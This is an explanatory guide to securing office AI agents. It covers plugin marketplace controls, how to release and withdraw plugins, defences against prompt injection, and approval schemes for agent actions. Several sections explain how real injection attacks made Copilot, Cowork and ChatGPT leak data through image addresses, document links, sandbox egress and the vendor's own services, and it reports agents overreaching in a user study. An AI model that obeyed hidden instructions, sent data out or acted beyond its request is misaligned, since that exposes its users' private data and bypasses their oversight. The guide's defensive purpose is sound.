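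Anthropic's administrator guide is inconsistent about when an automatic sync from GitHub runs. According to one passage, merging a pull request (a proposed change) or pushing a change directly to the branch triggers a sync. According to two others, the merged request must include a new plugin version number, and one of them adds that direct pushes don't trigger a sync. Anthropic's *Create and distribute a plugin marketplace*, written for developers, doesn't make clear which is correct. On GitLab, every push to the main branch triggers a sync if automatic syncing is on.

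A company using GitHub can test whether the marketplace automatically picks up direct pushes by pushing a harmless change to a plugin that is hidden from employees. Until it knows, it should protect the branch in case a bad push reaches employees, and start a manual sync after every fix in case the fix doesn't reach them automatically.

### The four installation settings

Claude has four settings for each plugin in a marketplace.

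| Setting | What the employee sees | Possible use at the distributor |
|---|---|---|
| Required | The plugin is installed, and she can't turn it off or remove it | A check on who receives outgoing email |
| Installed by default | The plugin is installed, but she can turn it off | supplier-report, for purchasing staff |
| Available to install | The plugin is in a list, and she can add it | A slide template that some teams like |
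| Not available | Nothing | A plugin that is still under review |

"Required" makes sense for a safety check, because an employee in a hurry might otherwise turn it off. But Anthropic notes that Cowork loads a different set of plugin components from Claude Code, so before relying on a hook to check recipients, the distributor should send a test email from Cowork to a wrong address and see whether the hook blocks it. For most other plugins, "Installed by default" is better, because an employee can turn off a faulty plugin without waiting for an administrator.

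On Enterprise plans, an administrator can give a group its own setting for a plugin, which replaces the organisation-wide one for that group's members. If someone belongs to groups with different settings, Claude applies the most permissive one. From most to least permissive, the settings are "Required", "Installed by default", "Available to install" and "Not available". Suppose the distributor sets supplier-report to "Installed by default" for Purchasing and "Not available" for Temporary Staff. Claude installs the plugin for a temporary worker who belongs to both groups.

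Anthropic explains that groups are meant to give teams the tools they need and aren't a security boundary. Using groups this way is reasonable for a slide template, since an employee who works for two departments should have the tools of both. But groups are a bad way to keep someone from using a plugin, because adding that person to another group can give them access.

To block the plugin reliably, the administrator sets it to "Not available" for the whole organisation and grants it only to groups whose members should all have it. The distributor would remove the plugin setting from the Purchasing group and grant the plugin to a new group of permanent purchasing staff. The temporary worker would then belong to no group that has the plugin.

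For plugins, the organisation-wide setting "Not available" is only a default, and a group's setting can override it. The policy for connector tools, by contrast, limits what any role can do. Blocking the plugin also doesn't protect the prices, because the temporary worker can still ask Claude about the supplier folder without the plugin if she can open it.

### What the allow and block lists miss

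Employees can also add their own marketplaces. An owner can use an allow list or a block list to restrict which ones they add. If a marketplace is on both lists, Claude blocks it. An allow list is usually safer, because a hostile publisher can get around a block list by opening a new repository under another name.

Anthropic documents several gaps in these controls.

| Gap | What could happen | What the distributor can do |
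|---|---|---|
| Claude and Cowork don't re-check marketplaces that somebody has already added | A marketplace added in March stays after the company forbids it in June | Set the lists before launch and remove older marketplaces by hand |
| The lists don't cover uploaded plugin files | An employee downloads a forbidden plugin and uploads it herself | Turn off user-created skills |
| Lists deployed to employees' computers apply only to Claude Code there | An employee adds the forbidden marketplace in Cowork instead | Set the lists in Claude's organisation settings |
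| In Claude and Cowork, the lists exempt marketplaces built by Anthropic | An employee installs a plugin that nobody at the company has reviewed | Remove the Knowledge Work marketplace, which is there by default, if no team needs it |
| "Required" and "Installed by default" plugins also install in Claude Code | A hook meant for purchasing runs on a programmer's computer | Review the hooks, or stop plugins from syncing to Claude Code |

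Turning off user-created skills presumably also stops the analyst from writing her own instructions for the monthly report, so she would have to ask an administrator to publish them for her. The distributor could leave the feature on during the pilot, when five people use Cowork, and turn it off before opening Cowork to all 400.

Hooks need particular attention because a programmer can't disable a required plugin in Claude Code. If the distributor wants plugins in Cowork only, it can stop them from syncing to Claude Code by setting `syncClaudeAiPlugins` to false in Claude Code's managed settings. Turning off Skills also stops the syncing and removes plugins that have already synced to Claude Code, but then nobody can use the company's marketplace. Turning off Cowork doesn't stop the syncing.

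Claude Code applies the lists more strictly than Cowork does. It checks them whenever somebody adds a marketplace or installs or updates a plugin, so it refuses new installations from a marketplace the company has since forbidden. But Anthropic doesn't mention removing the plugins an employee already has. These plugins will no longer receive security fixes but may well keep running, so the company should uninstall them as soon as it forbids the marketplace.

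The allow list also covers only the marketplace itself, and an allowed marketplace can contain plugins that install by running a command on the user's computer. Claude Code shows the command and prompts the user to accept it, but an administrator who doesn't want employees to make that decision can block such plugins with a separate setting.

### Distribution in other products

When a company runs Cowork through another provider's cloud, such as Amazon Bedrock, employees can't use Claude's usual plugin marketplace. Anthropic's *Extend Claude Cowork with third-party platforms* describes how IT can use device-management software to put plugin folders on each computer. Everybody who uses the computer gets the plugins, and a new version loads when the app restarts. Anthropic also supports a marketplace hosted in a repository or on a web server, and recommends this over folders. Updating one marketplace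 is probably easier than updating every computer, since some computers will be switched off.

OpenAI reportedly added separate Plugins and Marketplaces tabs to ChatGPT's administrator settings in October 2026, with a daily sync for imported marketplaces. If the sync runs daily, an urgent fix or an unreviewed change could take up to 24 hours to arrive. An administrator can check the timing by changing the description of a test plugin and noting when the new text appears. A new version of a ChatGPT plugin may also depend on actions that its app has just gained, so the company should check its setting for new actions at the same time.

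Microsoft's office controls apply to whole agents. An administrator can approve an agent, publish it to employees and block it later. This is convenient if one agent misbehaves, but if five agents contain the same faulty instructions, an administrator has to find and block all five.

GitHub, which Microsoft owns, has controls closer to Anthropic's for its programming assistant, Copilot. On 25 June 2026, GitHub (2026) released a public preview of an allow list for Copilot's command-line version and the code editor VS Code. The setting has the same name as Anthropic's, `strictKnownMarketplaces`. Administrators can also require individual plugins, or block a bad one in a mostly trustworthy marketplace. GitHub warns that these controls apply only after employees upgrade to a supported version, so a company should check which versions its programmers have before relying on them.

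### Automatic updates or fixed versions

Automatic updates quickly deliver both security fixes and hostile changes, such as the one in the fake Postmark connector. Pinning a plugin to one version blocks both until somebody approves the next version.

Reviewing an update is usually much quicker than reviewing a new plugin, because software can show which lines have changed since the previous version. The line used to steal the emails would have been easy to miss among more than 200 others, but a comparison with the previous version would have marked it as new. In a hypothetical case where the distributor has three plugins, each updated twice a month, and each comparison takes 20 minutes, reviewing the updates would take two hours a month. A complete rewrite of a plugin would take far longer to review.

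Waiting before installing an update also helps. A public warning about the fake connector appeared 11 days after its first upload, so a company that waited 14 days and checked for warnings before installing updates would have avoided the hostile version. The delay helps only if somebody else finds the problem, and it leaves known flaws unrepaired for two weeks. The distributor could wait 14 days for routine updates but review announced security fixes on the day they appear.

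Automatic updates make the most sense when nobody at the company has time to review plugins, since a fixed version that nobody revisits becomes less safe every month. Even then, it would be sensible to limit them to publishers the company already trusts with its data. Claude Code's defaults are similar. Anthropic says automatic updates are on for most of its official marketplaces and those added from claude.ai, and off for other publishers' marketplaces. An update doesn't affect an open session unless the user reloads her plugins.

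A version number doesn't reliably identify a plugin's contents. Claude Code skips an update if the version number hasn't changed, even if the files have. If a publisher repairs a flaw but forgets to change "1.4.0" to "1.4.1", employees who already have the plugin keep the flawed files, while a colleague who installs it the next day presumably gets the repaired ones, also numbered 1.4.0. If the publisher leaves the version number out, Claude Code uses the commit's identifier instead. This avoids the confusion, but every commit then counts as an update, however small. For a plugin from outside, the company can specify the exact commit, so that the files stay the same even if the publisher changes the version number or moves a label.

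### Releasing a plugin in stages

A staged release limits how many people a fault affects. For a new plugin on an Enterprise plan, the distributor could proceed as follows:

1. The owner uploads the reviewed files, and an administrator sets the plugin to "Not available" for the organisation.
2. The administrator creates a trial group of three purchasing employees and sets the plugin to "Available to install" for them.
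3. The three employees use it for a month on copies of real price lists, and the owner compares their spreadsheets with the supplier emails.
4. If the results are good, the administrator sets the plugin to "Installed by default" for permanent purchasing staff.
5. After another month, the owner decides whether any other department needs it.

The administrator should also check the marketplace's default setting before the first step, or the new plugin may reach everyone as soon as it arrives. On a Team plan, which has no group settings, the analyst could share a plugin she has built with the other two people in the trial if the company allows sharing.

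Such a trial is good at finding frequent faults. If a plugin causes 10% of runs to fail, 20 trial runs have an 88% chance of including at least one failure (1 − 0.9^20), assuming the runs are independent. If it causes 1% of runs to fail, the chance is only 18%. A malicious plugin that activates only on a particular date or for a particular customer could easily pass the trial, so the trial doesn't replace the review.

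Updates are harder to stage, because the group settings apply to a whole plugin, not to individual versions. If the owner uploads a new version of supplier-report under the same name, everyone who has the plugin gets it. She can instead upload it as supplier-report-test and give that to the trial group.

The three employees then have both plugins, and the agent may follow the old instructions. The employees have to turn off the old version themselves, which they can do only if it isn't "Required". An administrator can't do it for them by setting the old plugin to "Not available" for the trial group, because they also belong to the purchasing group and the more permissive setting applies. After the trial, the owner uploads the new files under the original name and deletes the test plugin.

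For Claude Code, Anthropic describes a cleaner method with two marketplaces, one for the stable version and one for the latest. The organisation uses device management to assign each group of computers to one of them. The settings in Anthropic's administrator console can't do this because they apply to everyone in the organisation.

### Withdrawing a plugin

Withdrawing a plugin is more urgent than releasing one and can fail in more ways. If the owner of the supplier-report plugin learns that it has been sending prices to a stranger, she needs to stop new installations, remove the existing copies and find out what the plugin has already done.

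1. Change the organisation-wide setting to "Not available", then do the same for every group that has its own setting. If the administrator forgets the second part, purchasing keeps the plugin.
2. Tell employees to close Claude and start it again, because the change takes effect only at the next session or plugin refresh. Pause any scheduled report that uses the plugin.
3. Save a copy of the files for the investigation, then delete the plugin from the marketplace. If the marketplace uses a repository, delete it there and start a manual sync.
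4. Confirm that the sync has succeeded. It can take up to 30 minutes, and if it fails, employees keep the last synced version. A formatting error in some other plugin could cause that failure, which is why the first step shouldn't wait for the repository.
5. Search the administrator's inventory for copies under other names, including plugins that employees have uploaded. If the plugin came from a public marketplace, forbid that marketplace and remove it wherever somebody has already added it.
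6. Check the computers themselves, starting with those of people who have used the plugin.

Claude Code keeps downloaded plugins in `.claude/plugins` in each user's home directory. IT can use its device-management software to search these folders for a plugin's name. Anthropic notes that each stored plugin's folder has a version string as its name, so the search can also show which version a computer has.

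Several things may remain after the marketplace stops offering the plugin.

| What remains | Why it remains | How to remove it |
|---|---|---|
| The plugin in an open session | A session keeps what it loaded at the start | Restart Claude |
| A copy that an employee installed herself in Claude Code | It didn't come through the company's sync | Uninstall it, or remove its marketplace, which uninstalls all the plugins from it |
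| A copy on a computer signed out of the company's account | Plugins installed from a claude.ai marketplace keep loading after sign-out | Uninstall it before the employee leaves |
| Other plugins that it needed | Claude Code leaves these in place when a user uninstalls the first plugin | Run the `claude plugin prune` command |
| Programs the plugin installed and files it changed | They are separate from the plugin | Restore the files; rebuild the computer if the plugin was hostile |
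| Access to the mailbox | The mail provider still has the employee's consent on record | Withdraw the consent at the provider and replace exposed passwords |

The distributor can't delete the prices the stranger has already received. It has to work out which suppliers' data the plugin handled and decide whom to tell.

The inventory also counts how many people have used each plugin in the last 30 days. The owner can use this count to estimate roughly how many computers to look for, but it does little to confirm a withdrawal. If 23 people used the plugin last week, the count could stay at 23 for several weeks after the last copy has gone. Searching the computers directly gives better evidence, and IT should repeat the search a week later to catch laptops that were switched off the first time.

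If a faulty plugin will take a day to fix, it is easier to hide it from everyone than to delete it from the marketplace and add it back later. Deleting it also deletes its group settings, so the repaired version could return with the marketplace's default setting and appear for people who never had the old one. The owner can also re-upload the previous files, but should give them a new version number so that Claude Code recognises the change.

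The distributor should rehearse these steps once with a harmless plugin before it has to carry them out in a hurry. One employee installs the plugin in Cowork, another installs it in Claude Code, and a third uploads her own copy. The administrator then withdraws the plugin and measures how long each copy keeps working. If the third copy is still running the next morning, the company should correct its upload settings before releasing any plugin that reads supplier prices.

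## Protecting agents from instructions hidden in emails and files

Reviewing plugins helps keep hostile code away from the distributor's agent, but it doesn't stop prompt injection. In a prompt injection, the agent follows instructions in a supplier's email as if the analyst had written them.

### Why a model confuses data with instructions

Well-written software keeps commands and data apart. When a customer types a name into a web form, the program passes the name to its database separately from the command to store it, so the database stores whatever the customer typed, even if it looks like a command.

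A language model has no separation between instructions and data. Michael and Roesner write that agents "unavoidably conflate" the two. The program around the model marks each message as coming from the developer, the user or a tool, but then joins the whole conversation into a single string, as Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025) explain in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*. Developers can train a model to give the user's messages more weight than text from a tool, but unusual wording can defeat this learned tendency.

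It's also hard to define what the model should ignore, because people often want an agent to act on what it reads. If a supplier asks the analyst to confirm an order by Thursday, the analyst may want the agent to draft a reply. AgentDojo, a set of simulated office, travel, banking and messaging tasks for testing these attacks, includes many banking tasks in which the agent must read a file and follow its instructions. Genuine and fraudulent bills both contain requests for payment, and whether the user wants to pay depends on facts that may not be in either document.

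### The three conditions for a leak

The software developer Simon Willison (2025) says an agent can leak data if it has three things, which he calls the "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to an attacker's text and a way to send data out. The distributor's agent has all three, because it holds every supplier's prices, reads strangers' emails and can send messages. If one supplier's email contained hidden text requesting the full price comparison, the agent could send it. Removing any one of the three conditions would prevent the leak.

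| What the company removes | How the job changes | Why the prices don't leak |
|---|---|---|
| Strangers' text | The analyst types the new prices into the sheet, and the agent only makes the slides | The agent never reads the hidden text |
| Private data | A separate run reads each supplier's email, with no access to the sheet or to other emails | The run has only what that supplier sent |
| The way out | The agent reads and compares but can't contact anything outside the company, and the analyst sends the slides | The agent may obey the hidden text but can't deliver the prices |

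The first option gives up most of the time the agent would save. The second saves more, because a short script can copy the results of each run into the sheet. The third requires more than removing the agent's "send" tool, because an agent usually has other ways to send data out. It looks easiest because the analyst already planned to send the slides herself. The second and third options also protect only the secrecy of the prices, so a hidden instruction could still make the agent record a false price.

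### Leaks in Microsoft's and Anthropic's products

In January 2025 the security researchers Aim Labs told Microsoft about EchoLeak, a flaw that let an outsider steal data from Microsoft 365 Copilot with a single email. The employee didn't have to open the email or click on anything. *EchoLeak* (2025), a case study, explains that Copilot put the data in the web address of an image in its answer. Outlook or Teams then loaded the image automatically, which sent the data out. Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot* reports that the attack could extract anything Copilot had gathered to answer a question, and that Microsoft completed the fix in May.

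The attack got past Microsoft's filter for injected instructions and its removal of outside links. Microsoft also restricted which sites could supply images, but the request went through an approved Microsoft address. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) records that Microsoft gave the flaw a severity score of 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database gave it 7.5. Microsoft knew of no attacks on customers.

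The same team, now part of Cato Networks, published three more flaws in Copilot on 3 December 2026 under the name ReLeak. Again, an employee only had to use Copilot normally after the attacker's email arrived. Infosecurity Magazine's *Three Zero-Click Vulnerabilities Discovered in Microsoft 365 Copilot* reports that an attacker could obtain emails, documents and financial information that the employee had permission to open. The data could leave in three ways:

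- Microsoft's search engine, Bing, fetched an image whose address contained the data.
- Copilot created a Word, Excel, PowerPoint or PDF file with a link that contained the data, and Microsoft's background systems opened the link.
- Copilot ran code that sent the data directly to an outside server.

The last of these worked even though Microsoft's documentation described the code sandbox as closed to outgoing traffic, according to Punto Informatico's *ReLeak*. The researchers reported the flaws between 29 July and 20 August, and Microsoft fixed them between 17 September and 15 November, so at least one flaw stayed open for 87 days or more after Microsoft learned of it. Cato knew of no affected customers, but its researchers concluded there had been "too little progress" since EchoLeak.

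Claude Cowork had a leak in January 2026, two days after Anthropic released a preview. PromptArmor's *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files* describes a document with hidden text that made Cowork upload a user's files to an attacker's account. Cowork's virtual machine blocked most outgoing traffic but allowed connections to Anthropic's service, where the attacker had the account. The stolen file contained financial figures and partial social security numbers. Cowork didn't ask the user to approve any step.

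PromptArmor, which sells monitoring for AI products, first showed the attack on Claude Haiku, a small model. In a second test, the stronger Opus 4.5 also leaked customer records. A researcher had reported the underlying flaw in Claude's chat before Cowork existed. On 16 January, Apostol (2026) reported in *Anthropic Claude Vulnerability Exposes Cowork AI to Data Exfiltration via Prompt Injection* that Anthropic had acknowledged the risk and was updating the virtual machine to restrict file access.

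In May, PromptArmor's *Microsoft Copilot Cowork Exfiltrates Files* showed that a message sent to the user could leak her data. Copilot Cowork normally asked before sending a message, but not when the user was the only recipient. The message could contain an outside image, and when the user opened it, the image request gave the attacker links for downloading her files. The attack worked in all five trials. It also worked when PromptArmor selected Opus 4.7, which found more documents to leak than the automatic model setting did.

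PromptArmor presented this as a risk of the product's design rather than a single bug. An administrator can reduce the risk by blocking downloads from a SharePoint site, but employees can then view its files only in a browser, not in the Word or Excel apps. That might be acceptable for a payroll archive, but the analyst couldn't work on her supplier sheet in the Excel app.

Apart from the direct upload in ReLeak, these leaks depended on features that look harmless, such as displaying a picture or contacting the vendor's own service. Switching off the agent's "send email" tool wouldn't have stopped any of them.

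### Training and filters

Vendors use two defences to try to make the model less likely to obey hidden text. They train the model to ignore instructions from the wrong source, and they run classifiers, separate models that scan for signs of an attack. Neither requires work from the distributor, and both usually leave the agent able to do its tasks.

Without such defences, older models were easy to mislead. In *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026) tested browser agents on simulated versions of GitLab and the discussion site Reddit. Attacks diverted the agents in 14.6% to 61.1% of tests, depending on the model and the site. These figures include tests in which the agent strayed from its task without completing the attacker's goal. The models ranged from GPT-4o to o4-mini, so current ones probably resist the same attacks better.

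Costa and colleagues tested a simple filter on AgentDojo. Before starting, a model chose which tools the task needed and removed the rest. With GPT-4o, this cut successful attacks from 152 to 20. The filter works much like limiting permissions to the task, and in both cases an attacker can still misuse the tools that remain.

Fixed tests also tend to make these defences look stronger than they are, because a real attacker can change the wording until an attack works. Kolluri and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Nasr and colleagues in which attackers beat a combination of two training methods every time and got past 12 other defences with similar ease. Cato's researchers used AI agents to write and test their attacks on Copilot, so trying many versions no longer takes much human effort.

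A low success rate per attempt can understate the risk. If a hidden instruction works 1% of the time and each attempt is independent, an attacker who sends 100 emails has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. In practice, attempts aren't independent, because an attacker learns from failures and a vendor may notice the pattern. When comparing products, the distributor should still ask how often an attacker succeeds within, say, 100 attempts, as well as on the first.

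### Labelling data

With information-flow control, ordinary software allows or blocks an action based on where the data came from. Each piece of data carries one label that marks it as trusted or untrusted and another that lists who may read it. The labels stay with the data as the agent works. Anything the agent derives from both trusted and untrusted text counts as untrusted, and only people who may read all the sources may read the result.

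Suppose the company labels supplier A's prices as readable by A and the distributor's managers, and supplier B's as readable by B and the managers. The permitted readers of a sheet that combines them are:

{A, managers} ∩ {B, managers} = {managers}

Before the agent sends a message, the software checks that either the agent decided to send it before reading any untrusted text or every recipient may read the contents. If the agent reads supplier A's email and then tries to send the sheet to an unfamiliar address, the message meets neither condition, so the software blocks it, however persuasive the hidden text was. The software allows the slides for the 12 managers because all of them may read the contents.

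Reading a single email would make everything the agent does afterwards untrusted, which would block much of its ordinary work. FIDES, which Costa and colleagues built at Microsoft, reduces this problem by hiding untrusted text from the main model, which receives only a placeholder such as "email 7". To get information from the email, the main model queries a second model that has no tools. FIDES can restrict the second model's answer to "yes" or "no", which leaves almost no room for an instruction.

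With the two rules switched on, none of the attacks in AgentDojo succeeded. The benchmark's automatic scorer counted three as successful against FIDES, but the researchers inspected them and concluded that none was a real breach. However, the agent completed far fewer tasks with the rules on. The table shows the results with GPT-4o when nobody was attacking.

| Type of task | Basic agent, no rules | Basic agent with rules | FIDES with rules |
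|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Slack messages | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |

Costa and colleagues report that FIDES completes 8% more tasks on average than a basic agent, but this compares the last two columns. For a company choosing between FIDES and an unprotected agent, the relevant comparison is between the first and last columns, where the simple average falls from 84% to 50%. Some of that loss came from GPT-4o's mistakes with the placeholders. With the reasoning model o1, FIDES completed 68% of travel tasks instead of 41%. In other cases the rules worked as intended, such as when they stopped the agent from making a payment on instructions in a file.

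Kolluri and colleagues, most of them also at Microsoft, argue that this comparison is unfair to FIDES. In a real office, an unprotected agent would have to ask a person before every important action, and the benchmark doesn't count those interruptions. Their system, Prudentia, gives the model the rules so it can plan around them. It can also ask the user to trust a whole document once, so that an email listing ten jobs requires one approval instead of ten.

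With o4-mini, FIDES completed 75.7% of tasks and needed 36.8 human decisions across the tasks it completed. Prudentia completed 73.2% and needed 19.2 decisions. When nobody was available to answer, Prudentia completed 59.1% of tasks with o3-mini, compared with 50.1% for FIDES and 24.3% for an agent that had to ask before every important action. Labels would therefore help most with jobs that run overnight. But if the analyst declares an email trustworthy without noticing the hidden text, the software will trust that text too.

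Prudentia also blocked every attack in the browser tests and, with each model, completed at least as many tasks as the unprotected agent. But those tasks suited it unusually well, because they required the agent to post a comment or vote for a post, which it could do without reading what strangers had written.

### Separating planning from reading

CaMeL, a system that Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, also uses separate models for planning and reading. The planning model sees the user's request but not the emails. It writes the plan as a program, and a second model extracts information from the emails while the program runs. Hidden text may corrupt that information, but it can't add a step to the program. *APPA* (2026), a paper on information-flow control, groups CaMeL with earlier two-model designs.

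However, the plan can't depend on what the agent finds, as Kolluri and colleagues explain. CaMeL could look up each supplier's price and put it in the sheet, because those steps are the same every month. It would struggle with "read my email and deal with anything urgent", because the steps depend on what the emails say. FIDES lets the main model read such text but then restricts what it may do. Kolluri and colleagues say that systems such as CaMeL and FIDES lose up to 30% of AgentDojo tasks. This is presumably an average across the benchmark, because FIDES lost more than that in banking.

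Office products may not offer either system soon. Michael and Roesner examined five commercial agents in May and June 2026, including Claude Cowork and ChatGPT, and found that they relied mostly on frequent approval prompts or on automatic reviewers. The distributor can still build a simple version of the separation for its monthly report:

1. A mail rule saves each supplier's price list in its own folder, so that the reading agent needs no access to the mailbox.
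2. A reading agent opens one folder per run. It has no web access and no tool that sends messages.
3. The reading agent returns only an item code, a price, a currency and a delivery date for each product.
4. A script rejects any row with an unknown item code or currency, or with words where a price or date should be.
5. A second agent makes the slides from the finished sheet and never opens the suppliers' files.

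The fixed columns give the reading agent little room to pass on a hidden instruction. They also leave out useful remarks, such as a supplier's warning that prices will rise again in January, so the analyst has to read the covering emails herself. She should also check any large change in price, because a script can't verify that a plausible number is correct.

### Closing the ways out

Network limits deal with the third condition by restricting which outside addresses the agent can contact. As of late November 2026, Claude's network setting doesn't restrict several of the ways Cowork can connect to outside systems, so an owner has to handle those separately.

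| Way out of Cowork | Does the network setting cover it? | What the owner can do |
|---|---|---|
| Code that Claude runs | Yes, in sessions that start after the change | Allow only the destinations the job needs |
| Web search | No | Turn it off |
| Web fetch | No | Test it, because it opens only search results and addresses the user has shared |
| MCP connectors | No | Block tools that send or share data |
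| Claude in Chrome | No | Turn it off |

The restriction on web fetch should stop Claude from opening an address made up in response to a hidden instruction. It is less clear whether a link in an email counts as shared once the analyst asks Claude to read the email. The distributor can test this by emailing itself a link to a page it controls, asking Claude to follow the link and checking whether the page receives a visit. The distributor should also turn off Cowork's built-in browser, which has a separate switch and is on by default in most organisations.

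A company's firewall may not help if the agent runs in the vendor's cloud. In an attack called ShadowLeak, a hidden instruction in an email made ChatGPT's Deep Research tool collect data from a Gmail inbox and send it to an attacker. The request came from the vendor's computers, so the company's monitoring might not have recorded it. *Compositional Threat Analysis* reports that the researchers' attack succeeded in every repeated test.

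OpenAI announced a broader restriction in February 2026, in *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT*. According to OpenAI's *Lockdown Mode*, as of early December, the setting turns off Deep Research and agent mode, and ChatGPT can read only stored copies of web pages. It may not display images in ordinary answers, and it can't download files for analysis, though employees can still upload them. Someone who researches new suppliers would lose a lot, but an analyst who uploads the price lists can produce the monthly report without any of the missing features.

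Lockdown Mode doesn't turn off every connected app in a workspace an administrator manages. A mail app that could send messages before may still be able to. The administrator therefore has to decide which apps and actions members in Lockdown Mode may use. OpenAI recommends against any action in an untrusted app, and against write actions whose results an attacker might see. It considers reading from a trusted app less risky, although the app can still supply the private data an attacker wants.

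For the distributor, this would mean letting the agent read the supplier files and write to an internal sheet, but not to one shared with suppliers. Internal messages are harder to judge. OpenAI's guidance allows write actions with caution if only trusted people can see the results, but the leak in Copilot Cowork began with a message that only the user could see. The distributor should also check whether its mail program loads external images automatically.

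A company's plan affects how firmly it can enforce Lockdown Mode. In a managed workspace, an administrator assigns it through a role, and a workspace owner has to remove a member from that role to restore full access. Employees with a self-serve Business account can turn it off for a single chat. Lockdown Mode does not affect network access in Codex, so programmers need separate limits.

### Attacks that still get through

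A hidden instruction can do harm without sending any data out. If hidden text in a supplier's file makes the agent record a price of €4.10 instead of €4.90, the false figure goes to the 12 managers, who are allowed to read it. Information-flow control can require trusted data for a particular step, but the monthly report depends on untrusted figures from suppliers. OpenAI warns that hidden text can still cause wrong answers in Lockdown Mode. The best protection is still for the analyst to check the figures against the original price lists herself, without asking the same agent to confirm them.

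The strongest results also assume that the user, the main model and the tools are trustworthy. In both of PromptArmor's main demonstrations, the hostile text was in a file the user had uploaded as a skill. Labels wouldn't help if the company marked that skill as trusted.

No one has solved the case in which the analyst wants the agent to read a stranger's request and act on it. FIDES and CaMeL mostly refuse such requests or ask a person. A more capable model may recognise more of the attacks, but it can also do more damage when it misses one. Opus 4.7, for example, leaked additional files.

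The distributor can test its agent with a made-up price list that contains a harmless request, such as adding the word "heron" to an empty column. If the word appears, the agent has followed text it should have treated as data, and the distributor should remove one of the three conditions before using real prices. The distributor should keep its other limits in place even if the word doesn't appear, because the test tried only one wording, once.

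## Deciding who approves each action

Even with limited permissions and reviewed plugins, an agent can still take actions that are right in some cases and wrong in others. The distributor's agent may have permission to email the 12 managers, for example, but someone has to decide whether this month's slides are fit to send. A company can handle such decisions in three ways. An approval prompt stops the agent until a person allows or refuses the action. A standing rule sets in advance whether the agent may take a kind of action, must ask first or is forbidden to take it. An automatic reviewer is a model that decides in a person's place.

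Most products mix these approaches. A standing rule may forbid deletions, allow searches and send everything else to the employee. An automatic reviewer may refer the actions it can't judge to a person.

### What each arrangement does well

An approval prompt lets the analyst use knowledge that isn't in the agent's settings. She may know that one of the 12 managers left on Friday, or that a supplier phoned this morning to withdraw a price. She also knows best what she meant by her request. She sees the prompt before the agent acts, when refusing takes only a few seconds.

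A standing rule applies the same way to the three-hundredth action as to the first. Its writer can think it over and show it to a colleague, which people rarely do with an approval prompt that interrupts their work. The rule also applies at night, when nobody is there to respond to a prompt. If ordinary software enforces it, a cleverly worded email can't change the result. A rule against emailing anyone outside the company doesn't hinder the agent's work on the monthly report, because that task never requires it.

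An automatic reviewer can judge cases that nobody foresaw. It could allow an email that sends the slides to the managers, but stop the same email if the attachment were a folder of contracts. It can also examine hundreds of steps, a task that would bore a person. For some actions, it may be a better judge than the employee. If the agent writes a short program to read a scanned price list, an analyst who can't read code can't tell whether the program is safe, so asking her to approve it achieves little.

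### An experiment that compared all three

In August 2026, Yan had 113 people supervise the same simulated day under one of the three arrangements. The participants lived in the United States, didn't work in software and received $10 for a session of about 11 minutes. A scripted assistant handled their email and calendar, got them to the airport and finished their trip plans. This work involved 18 actions, 11 of which were needed for what the participant had requested, such as booking a $35 ride to the airport. The other seven were overreach, such as reading bank transactions to help with the trip budget or buying a $25 lounge pass.

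Participants in one group allowed or refused every action themselves. For a second group, Claude Sonnet 5 had judged each action beforehand, letting eight run and passing ten to the participant. Participants in the third group first set standing rules for four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing, deleting, and accessing private information. For each kind, they chose "do it automatically", "ask me first" or "never". Five actions fell outside these categories and ran automatically.

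| | Person approves every action | Automatic reviewer passes some actions to a person | Person sets standing rules first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Prompts per participant | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Overreach that went ahead | 40.3% | 46.1% | 60.4% |
| Average time spent, including setting rules | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

People who saw every action still let two in five of the unwanted ones through. After statistical adjustment, the standing rules blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than approving every action did (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1), and 14.5 points less than the arrangement with an automatic reviewer (3.2 to 25.8). The second difference was no longer statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons, so it is weaker evidence.

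The rules failed mostly because they left the decision to the participants, who chose "ask me first" for 114 of their 140 rules. As a result, participants were asked about 199 overreach actions and approved 133 of them. Another 15 overreach actions ran automatically because a rule allowed them. Participants had therefore explicitly approved about 90% of the overreach that went ahead in this group.

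Nobody knows why these participants approved so much more than the people who saw every action. They may have felt that their rules already protected them. Or the stricter participants may have chosen "never", leaving the more lenient ones to answer prompts, but this can't explain the whole gap, because the 60.4% already counts the actions that "never" rules blocked. Most people in every group let the assistant phone the airport to confirm the flight, but the gap remains when that call is excluded. Without it, participants approved 32% of the overreach prompts when they saw every action, and 61% when the prompts came from their own "ask" rules.

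Some people also changed their minds. Before the simulated day, participants had said how they would want an assistant to handle several examples. In 56 cases, someone had answered "never" to an example, chosen "ask" for that category and then been asked to approve a matching overreach action. They approved the action in 24 of those cases.

The 16 "never" rules that participants set blocked 31 overreach actions, but they also blocked 11 necessary ones. In the private-information category, every action was overreach, so "never" would have blocked them all without interrupting any necessary work. Only ten of the 35 participants chose "never" for that category, while 23 chose "ask", but they couldn't have known when they set their rules that every action would be overreach. The distributor has an advantage over them because it knows what the monthly report requires and can forbid everything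 else.

These results need some caution because Yan was the study's only author and the participants had no real money or messages at stake. The four categories were broad, and overreach made up seven of the 18 actions, presumably a far larger share than in a normal office. Yan also added participants to the standing-rules group after random assignment had finished, although the gaps were slightly larger among the 94 people who took part before that.

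The experiment provides very little evidence about how well automatic reviewers catch overreach. Sonnet 5 referred all seven overreach actions to the participants, so a person approved every one that went ahead in that group. Participants in all three groups reported feeling in control. Employees may therefore tell their company that they feel in control of the agent even if they approve most of the actions they should refuse.

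### Approval fatigue

People who see many approval prompts tend to stop reading them, a problem known as approval fatigue. Programmers have dealt with these prompts for longer than office staff. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners between June and August, one of whom complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something". They then surveyed 115 practitioners. Of the 107 who answered the questions on permissions, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skimmed them and 20.6% said they approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time, and the true share is probably higher because people were describing their own habits.
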